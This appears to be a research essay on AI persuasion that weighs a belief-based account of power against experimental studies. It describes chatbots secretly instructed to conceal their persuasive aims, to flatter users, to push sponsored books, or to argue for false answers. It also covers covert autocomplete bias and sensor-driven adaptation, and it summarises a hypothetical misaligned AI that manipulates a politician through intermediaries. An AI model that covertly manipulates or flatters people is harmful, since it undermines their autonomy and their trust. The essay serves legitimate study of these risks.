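A threat works by changing what someone expects the threatener to do. Persuasion is often about something else, such as whether rent control makes housing cheaper, and a persuader succeeds by changing these content beliefs. Her listeners usually also have source beliefs, which are about who she is, what she wants and whether she knows the subject. If nobody could persuade people who lacked the right source beliefs, that would give some support to a belief-based account of power, since a persuader cannot fall back on force.

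One way to test whether persuasion depends on beliefs about the speaker is to give many people the same arguments while varying those beliefs. This is hard with human speakers, because someone who knows her audience thinks she is a fraud will probably argue differently. It is easier with AI models, because researchers can use the same model with the same instructions in thousands of conversations without giving it any sign of what each listener has heard about it.

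When a campaign uses a chatbot to promote a policy, it is more natural to say that the campaign, rather than the chatbot, has power over the people who change their minds, because the campaign chose the policy. But those people may have beliefs about the chatbot, the campaign, or both.

### How persuasive AI models have become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. About 4,000 people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of these persuaders, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

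| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Among people who had opposed a policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to. This share is closer to Dahl's measure of power, *M*, but to get *M* we would also have to subtract the share who would have changed sides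 anyway.

AI models can also persuade people to donate money, at least in small amounts. In another of these experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model raised the average gift by about 21p, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7p.

These effects mostly fade. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So a single conversation gives whoever runs the chatbot little lasting power over what people think. Nobody has yet measured the effect of weekly conversations.

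The AI models' main advantage seems to be that they supply more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI model to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The claims didn't have to be true. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

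Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight sets of instructions on 19 models, with almost 77,000 participants. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than either. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

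*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of evidence more directly by removing it. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI model tried to talk them out of it. Their confidence in the theory fell by an average of 10.9 points out of 100. It fell by only 3.8 points when the model was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, although the model still told them that the theory was false. Instructing the model to inform people rather than persuade them worked about as well as the original instructions.

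A drop in persuasion when evidence is removed doesn't show that source beliefs matter little. Someone who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes can't check most of them, so she may accept them because of what she thinks of the speaker. Evidence would then work partly through source beliefs, and removing it would weaken persuasion just as much as if she had judged the claims on their merits. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change source beliefs while keeping the evidence the same.

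### Believing that the speaker is human

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, varied what readers were told about who wrote a short message. An AI model wrote the messages about four policies on which few people have strong views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They showed the messages to 1,601 Americans. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label.

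The messages shifted support for the policies by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. The estimated effect of the AI label, compared with the human label, was a reduction of about one point, with a plausible range from a three-point reduction to a one-point increase. A small effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely. Both labels included the word "expert", however, so the result might not hold for a comparison between "a chatbot" and "a professor".

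The result was similar for conversations about conspiracy theories and other beliefs that experts reject. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they would be talking to an AI and others that it would be an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, and the drops did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is a weaker test than it looks, because only 45% of the people in the "expert" group clearly wrote about their partner as a human. Another 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

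One experiment did find that an AI model was more persuasive when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had an AI model argue with them about a conspiracy theory. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this convincing, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew it was an AI and by about 13 among those who thought it was human.

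The gap may be smaller than that. Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, about a third of that group, and people who doubt what researchers tell them may also be harder to persuade. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would have reduced the drop from 13 points to about 9. But a real difference would not be surprising, because people may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health.

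Perceived neutrality may explain the difference. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who gave higher ratings for neutrality changed their minds more. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have thought their partner neutral because the conversation had persuaded them. If neutrality does explain the difference, the speaker's supposed identity mattered mainly because of what participants inferred from it about the speaker's aims.

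Beliefs about who is speaking can also affect how carefully people judge an argument. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to evaluate comments that contained logical fallacies. The fallacies were more likely to mislead people who thought a human had written the comment, with or without help from an AI.

Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, whereas you can judge an argument that rent control discourages building without knowing who or what produced it.

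So beliefs about who is speaking matter when the content gets its force from its source, and perhaps on a few sensitive subjects. People didn't have to think they were dealing with a human to be persuaded in any of these experiments. They didn't have to think they were dealing with an AI either, so deference to machines can't be the only reason chatbots persuade people.

### Knowing what the speaker is trying to do

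An EU rule that took effect on 2 August 2026 requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice on 1,500 UK adults in the week before the rule took effect. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

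One group got no notice. Another saw a label before and during the conversation saying it was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and could also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 when people could also read the instructions.

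In every group behind the first two figures, 98–99% of people said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no label. The label therefore added nothing to what they already knew. This counts against a rule that relies on such labels to protect people from persuasive chatbots, but it doesn't show whether believing they are talking to an AI affects how easily people are persuaded, because almost everyone believed it. The experiments by Gallegos, Boissin and Ballot and their colleagues are better evidence on that question, since they produced differences in what people believed.

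Nearly everyone in all three groups knew that the chatbot was an AI, so the fall to 6.3 points must come from what people in the third group learned about its aims and instructions. These people didn't simply lose interest. They wrote slightly more messages than the people who had seen no notice, and they reported arguing back more in their own minds than the people who had seen only the label.

It was reasonable to become harder to persuade, even for someone who believed every fact the chatbot mentioned. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about a policy, and seven favour it if it is good but only three if it is bad. You think both are equally likely, and then somebody tells you three facts, all in its favour.

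If you think he picked the three facts at random, they are strong evidence that the policy is good. The chance that all three would be favourable is about 29% for a good policy and under 1% for a bad one, so by Bayes' rule you should go from 50% to 97% sure that the policy is good. But if you think he looked for favourable facts, you should stay at 50%, because he could have found three whether the policy was good or bad. So your conclusion from the same three facts can depend entirely on a source belief about why he chose them.

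With real policies, even a one-sided speaker can surprise you with a fact more important than anything you expected to hear. This may be one reason the instructions halved the chatbot's effect rather than removing it.

It is hard to say which part of the disclosure mattered most. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even people who saw no notice had a reason to think the chatbot was taking sides. The third group also learned that somebody had told the chatbot to hide its aim. People may have reacted more to the secrecy than to the aim itself, and the researchers accept that the experiment can't separate the two.

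A result from Costello and colleagues fits this suspicion. They told one group in advance that the AI model would try to change their minds about their conspiracy theory, and confidence in the theory still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so the warning may well have had some effect, though probably less than the disclosure had in the British experiment. Someone who explains why she thinks the moon landings were fake and then reads a careful rebuttal can already see that the chatbot is arguing against her view.

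People also respond to whose side they think a speaker is on. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to persuade each person to accept the economists' view. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

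The strongest version of this warning used real facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump. On a five-step scale, agreement with the rejected view fell by 1.20 steps without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest one, 28% less. Most of the effect therefore remained, even among people who had just read that ChatGPT was on the other side. They also wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more.

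Knowing the speaker's aim made less difference to people choosing a book. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants picked an e-book with help from a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards sponsored books, which were a fifth of the total, chosen at random. Without a warning, 61.2% of people picked a sponsored book. With a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

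This may be because the speaker's motives matter less to that kind of decision. Someone who wants a detective novel can tell from the description whether a book is one, and it may not bother her that somebody profits from her choice. Someone deciding whether to support a policy has more reason to worry about what the speaker left out. The stakes were also low, since a bad choice would only have meant a dull book.

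### Warnings about flattery

A warning can change what people think of a chatbot without changing its influence much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as justified.

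One group saw no label on the chatbot, and a second saw a label that only identified it as an AI. A third group read a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being. The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither warning reliably changed how far people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

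The warnings lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, so even if the chatbot's influence depended heavily on trust, we should have expected its influence to change only slightly, and the experiment can't rule out a change that small. It does suggest that putting a warning above a chat window isn't enough to protect people.

People might accept such a warning and still do as the chatbot suggests. Someone who is sure she was right can agree that the chatbot flatters people who are wrong, but not think she is one of them. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and their warnings didn't reduce that feeling. If so, flattery's influence depends less on what people think of the speaker than on how the conversation makes them feel.

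People who had read the instructions of the chatbot that argued for policies knew beforehand which position it would take, so they knew what to argue against. By contrast, a warning that a chatbot "may" flatter you doesn't identify any particular sentence as flattery.

### Why the halved effect doesn't support the necessity claim

In these experiments, people's beliefs about the speaker's aims and loyalties affected persuasion more than their beliefs about whether it was a human or an AI. Learning a chatbot's instructions halved its effect on policy views, and learning that it favoured the other party cut its effect by about a quarter. A defender of a belief-based account might take this as evidence that power over people's opinions depends on what they believe about the persuader.

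The campaign behind the chatbot shifted people's views more when they didn't know its instructions, so in one sense its power did depend on what they believed. But the necessity claim is about belief in the power-holder's capabilities, not beliefs about its aims. People who read the instructions learned the chatbot's aim and method. They learned nothing that would make it seem less capable, and they might reasonably have thought it more capable because it had a definite plan.

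The defender could reply that the other groups assumed, without being told, that the chatbot was giving them a fair picture, and that the instructions removed this belief. That is quite plausible, and it would mean that about half of the effect depended on a belief about the source. But believing that a speaker is fair is different from believing that it is capable. People who took the chatbot for a neutral source may not have thought it had any power over them, yet they were easier to persuade than people who knew its purpose.

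Support still rose by 6.3 points among people who knew the chatbot's position, its method and its orders to hide its aim. A little of this may come from answering the same questions twice, but in another experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who chatted about an unrelated topic changed their ratings by only 1.4 points. Beliefs about the chatbot's aims halved persuasion, but this doesn't show that people must think a speaker is neutral to be persuaded.

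Perhaps the remaining 6.3 points depended on some other belief about the source, such as that AI models generally know the facts. That would be a belief about capability, which these disclosures did not address. The people who changed their minds presumably did so for reasons they accepted, which is all Forst requires, but those reasons could be about the policy rather than the chatbot.

The necessity claim also wrongly suggests that persuaders who want more power should reveal what they can do. That works for a robber whose victim doesn't know about the gun, but the campaign would have lost half of its effect by showing people what its chatbot was doing.

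## AI persuasion: belief in competence, and influence that goes unnoticed

To test the necessity claim directly on AI persuasion, researchers need to keep a model's abilities fixed, change people's beliefs about its competence, and see whether it still influences them.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which some people were shown how often an AI adviser had been right. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Each question had two possible answers, and people got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer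 every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The adviser disagreed with each participant in two of the first four conversations. So participants who saw the answers learned that a helpful adviser had been right in both disagreements, or that an unhelpful one had been wrong in both.

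### What a bad record costs an adviser

The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a false answer. About half of the students talked with the AI model. The rest saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer without giving reasons. The table gives the share who switched to the false answer.

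| Adviser | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, wrong four times | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, right four times | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, wrong four times | 6% | 16% |

The researchers estimate that about 3% would have switched by chance. So by Dahl's measure, an adviser that students had seen get everything right had a power of about 0.64 over their final answer, and one they had seen get everything wrong had a power of about 0.18. Among students who never saw the correct answers, the always-wrong adviser did slightly better (48% versus 38%), but that gap is small enough to be chance.

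Both advisers were GPT-4.5, which argued for wrong answers only because the researchers told it to. They were equally capable, so the gap between 67% and 21% reflects what students had learned about the adviser, as the degree claim predicts.

Someone who sees an adviser get four questions wrong may doubt its honesty rather than its ability. In the first experiment, students who saw this thought it about as likely that the adviser was making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as that somebody had told it to mislead them (5.9). If they mainly doubted its honesty, its influence fell because of what they believed about its aims.

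The adviser's actual accuracy made no difference to students who couldn't check it.

A hint contains no argument, so it can work only through what people think of its source. Conversations persuaded far more students than hints did, regardless of the adviser's record. The model's arguments therefore mattered as well as its reputation, and those arguments depend on what it can actually do.

Giving up an answer you feel 95% sure of isn't always foolish. Suppose your answer has a probability *c* of being right, and an adviser who is right with probability *r* disagrees with you. If your mistakes and the adviser's are unrelated, the chance that you are right and it is wrong is in proportion to *c*(1 − *r*), and the chance of the reverse is in proportion to *r*(1 − *c*). So you should switch when

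*r*(1 − *c*) > *c*(1 − *r*),

which simplifies to *r* > *c*. If you really were right 95% of the time, you should defer only to an adviser who did even better. But 45% of the answers that people in these experiments gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so *c* was nearer to 0.55. An adviser who had been right four times out of four deserved some deference. It then talked two-thirds of the students out of a correct answer.

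### Following an adviser you think is bad

The first experiment is a harder test for the necessity claim. All 123 students saw the correct answers, and the last question was one they felt unsure about. The always-right adviser persuaded 95% of students to switch their answer, the half-right one 80%, and the always-wrong one 61%. About 40% would have switched by chance. Afterwards, the students rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation. They gave the always-wrong one an average of 2.5 out of 7, although most of them had just followed it.

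A defender of the necessity claim can answer that 2.5 isn't the bottom of the scale, and that the students who switched may have been those who thought best of the adviser. A weak suspicion is enough for a threat to work, so perhaps a little confidence in an adviser is enough for advice to work. But a shopkeeper who thinks an extortionist is probably bluffing may still have good reason to pay, whereas on a question with two answers, advice from someone you think is usually wrong is a reason to pick the other answer. So at least some of these students probably switched because they found the argument itself convincing. People with firm views were much less likely to be swayed by an adviser they doubted. In the third experiment, 21% followed an adviser they had seen fail four times, which was not reliably more than expected by chance.

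People can also sense that one adviser is more accurate without being more likely to follow it. In the second experiment, nobody saw the correct answers. Students still sensed that the always-right adviser made fewer mistakes than the other two, but all three advisers persuaded about the same share of students, between 88% and 90%.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI models starts high and then falls. In their fourth experiment, some people had a human adviser instead of an AI model. Nobody told them which kind they had, though 94% of those with an AI model guessed correctly. When adviser and participant disagreed in their first conversation, AI models persuaded 83% of people and human advisers persuaded 50%. A good record can also make an adviser more persuasive. In the third experiment, the adviser that was always right persuaded 38% of students who hadn't seen its record and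 67% of those who had.

A good record also helped AI models more than human advisers. After four correct answers, an AI model persuaded 90% of people in the final conversation, compared with 55% after a mixed record. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. This may be because a person who happens to have the right answer can't always explain it. One human adviser argued for a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". A reputation for being right seems to help most when the adviser can also explain the answer convincingly.

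These experiments used short conversations about facts, and participants earned nothing for being right. People might be more careful with advice about their savings or health, but they might also be less careful, since it can take years to find out that such advice was wrong.

### The AI placebo effect

A sugar pill can make a patient feel better because she expects it to. Researchers have looked for a similar effect with AI, in which people do better because they think a capable system is helping them.

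von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. Each student did the task three times. In one round, the researchers claimed that AI was correcting jerky movements. In another, they claimed that AI was adapting the mouse to the student's heart rate and sweating, which a sensor under the left hand appeared to measure. Neither system existed. To make the story convincing, the researchers even staged a small set-up error.

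Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other rounds. The average was 3.6 out of 7 for the plain mouse and 5.6 for each of the supposed AI versions. Their performance barely changed. On a standard measure that combines speed and accuracy, they scored 5.54 with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the supposed AI versions. Their ratings of effort and usability didn't reliably improve either, although none of them suspected a trick and several called the first AI version smoother or faster in interviews.

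An experiment with 28 people could easily miss a small effect, and other results are mixed. Von Felten and colleagues report that one earlier study found that sham AI made people react faster, while another found that it improved only their impressions of how they had done. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment in which players enjoyed a game more because they expected its AI to adapt to them, though it didn't. In another study, calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed what people thought of it but not how far they followed its advice.

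Expecting help did not make the students in the mouse experiment faster, so their belief stayed false. If it had, the belief would have helped to make itself true, as belief in the imaginary fighters did for Hobbes's captain. A company that sells such a mouse might still gain some power over its customers, since people presumably buy what they expect to work. Their belief may be enough to sell the mouse, at least until they compare it with their old one.

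### Influence that people don't notice

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant with a hidden bias for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

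Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues have since run two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all (reported in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, an AI model suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested view than those of people who wrote without suggestions.

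About 30% of the people who had the assistant never accepted a suggestion, and their views seem to have shifted too. They may differ from the rest in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and this had less effect than the suggestions did, so information alone doesn't explain the suggestions' effect.

The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Most people called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

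The researchers warned some of these people beforehand that the assistant was biased, but their opinions moved just as much. Telling people afterwards didn't work either, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American that "nothing helped". So a defender of the necessity claim can't easily explain the influence by saying that people trusted the assistant because they thought it was balanced.

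The researchers don't know why the suggestions change people's opinions. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another possibility, that writers with such an assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the ideas on the screen. Writers still decide what to keep, but whoever sets the assistant's slant helps decide what they consider.

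#### A chatbot that reads your pulse

A chatbot can also adapt to people in ways they can't see. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and held four spoken conversations with a chatbot, which argued against an opinion they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size after each turn, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants didn't know about this until halfway through the session.

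Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, they shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position, on a seven-point scale, when it had the readings. They moved towards its position in 25 of the 47 conversations where it had the readings and 12 of the 46 where it didn't.

The study is small, and the readings may not explain the result, because the chatbot received them together with extra instructions. When it had the readings, it also asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which may have been more persuasive in themselves. In a preliminary test, however, judges nearly always saw the chatbot adapt its replies to emotion when it had both the readings and the instructions, but rarely when it had only one.

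After the researchers revealed the sensing, average persuasiveness ratings dropped from 3.2 in the second conversation to 2.0 in the third. People had just learned that the chatbot could do more than they had thought, so the degree claim predicts a rise, but tiredness or the order of the conversations might also explain the drop. Their opinions still moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. Even after the reveal, they couldn't tell how it was using the readings, and one said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

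#### The limits of stealth

Covert influence can also be very weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 US voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only in passing, when the subject came up naturally. This moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued with them about basic income, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical referendum, these effects would amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

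The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, so it would probably have faded with time. But the covert effect was tiny from the start, mainly because basic income seldom came up. Although the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Even if the other 60% accounted for the whole effect, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations among them.

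When the researchers instead paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it, views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The covert chatbot seems to have lacked opportunities to persuade more than the ability to do so. A writing assistant has many such opportunities, because it can make suggestions throughout an essay on a subject the writer is already thinking about.

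### Does doubting an AI protect you?

Someone who thinks AI models are overrated may conclude that they can't have much influence over her. Her reasoning needs at least three premises:

1. If she doubts that an AI is competent, she will discount what it tells her.
2. She can tell when an AI is affecting what she reads, hears or writes.
3. An AI can affect her only by changing her own beliefs.

The first premise is partly true. Students who had seen an adviser fail four times followed it much less, and a short warning can also reduce an AI model's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with an AI model, some participants read a warning that such models sometimes make unintentional mistakes and that people can also prompt them to persuade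 or manipulate. The warning cut the change in their views by about half but hardly lowered their general trust in AI.

People can also distrust AI in general and still find a particular argument convincing. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), trust in AI did not predict who would reverse a moral judgement after a model argued against it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people acted as a language model in training. The exercise made them harder to persuade, but trust in AI again did not predict who was persuaded. Studies like these can miss a weak connection, and Orchinik and Rand cite others in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded. Distrusting AI in general may make people slightly harder to persuade, but being on guard in the particular conversation seems to matter more.

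In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in a field were no harder to persuade about it, but people who enjoy thinking hard were more difficult to persuade. Ibrahim and colleagues mention another obstacle to resisting persuasion, the third-person effect. This is the tendency to accept that other people have a bias while doubting that you have it yourself.

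Warnings halved the effect of political conversations with chatbots but did not reduce the effect of biased autocomplete. One possible explanation is that people who are on guard can treat a chatbot as an opponent and argue back, whereas autocomplete suggests phrases while they are busy finishing their own sentences.

The autocomplete and sensing experiments also undermine the second premise, because doubt does little to protect people from influence they haven't noticed. Most people who used the biased assistant didn't notice the bias, and people who knew a chatbot was reading their pulse couldn't tell how it was using the information.

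The third premise is false. A bank that screens loan applications with an AI model can turn down an applicant who thinks the model is useless. An AI can also influence a doubter through the people around her. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI systems much more capable than today's, describes a hypothetical one trying to turn a politician against a loyal adviser. The AI tells her that the adviser is undermining her, and she hears something similar from her chief of staff, a think-tank report and letters from voters, all of which trace back to the AI. She could doubt everything the AI told her directly and still believe her chief of staff. The AI would then depend on the chief of staff's belief in its competence rather than the politician's, just as a ruler depends on what his guards think even if his subjects despise him.

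### Whether societies resist

A common reply is that people adapt to new forms of persuasion. Unlike a computer with a security flaw, which stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it, people who meet a new trick become suspicious, warn each other and push back. Some evidence supports this. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people soon noticed. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that wanted to change many minds would have to do it openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

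Social resistance to open bids for power is real, but it can give way when people are frightened or desperate. Lenin and Hitler both set out their aims in print years before they took power, and their societies failed to stop them. Most people with such ambitions fail, and both men needed a crisis to succeed.

Resistance would also be harder if an AI were nearly always right. *Powerful misaligned AIs* argues that trusting such an AI would usually be in people's interest, so the danger wouldn't feel like meeting a salesman, and those who refused would fall behind. People who trusted it would then have little reason to suspect the one false claim. This scenario is speculative, but the third experiment by Jones and colleagues was a small version of it, since the adviser that won over two-thirds of the students had just been right four times in a row. The essay offers some hope that competing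 AI systems might expose each other's lies, but cautions that they might not always want to, or be in a position to.

Researchers can detect an influence that hardly any of the people affected notice. Most people in the autocomplete experiments denied that the assistant had affected them, but a comparison with people who wrote without it showed that it had. Outsiders could run the same test on a commercial writing assistant if they could use it in the same form as its customers. Publishing any bias they found might not protect those customers, since warnings didn't work on the participants. Somebody would have to make the company change the suggestions.
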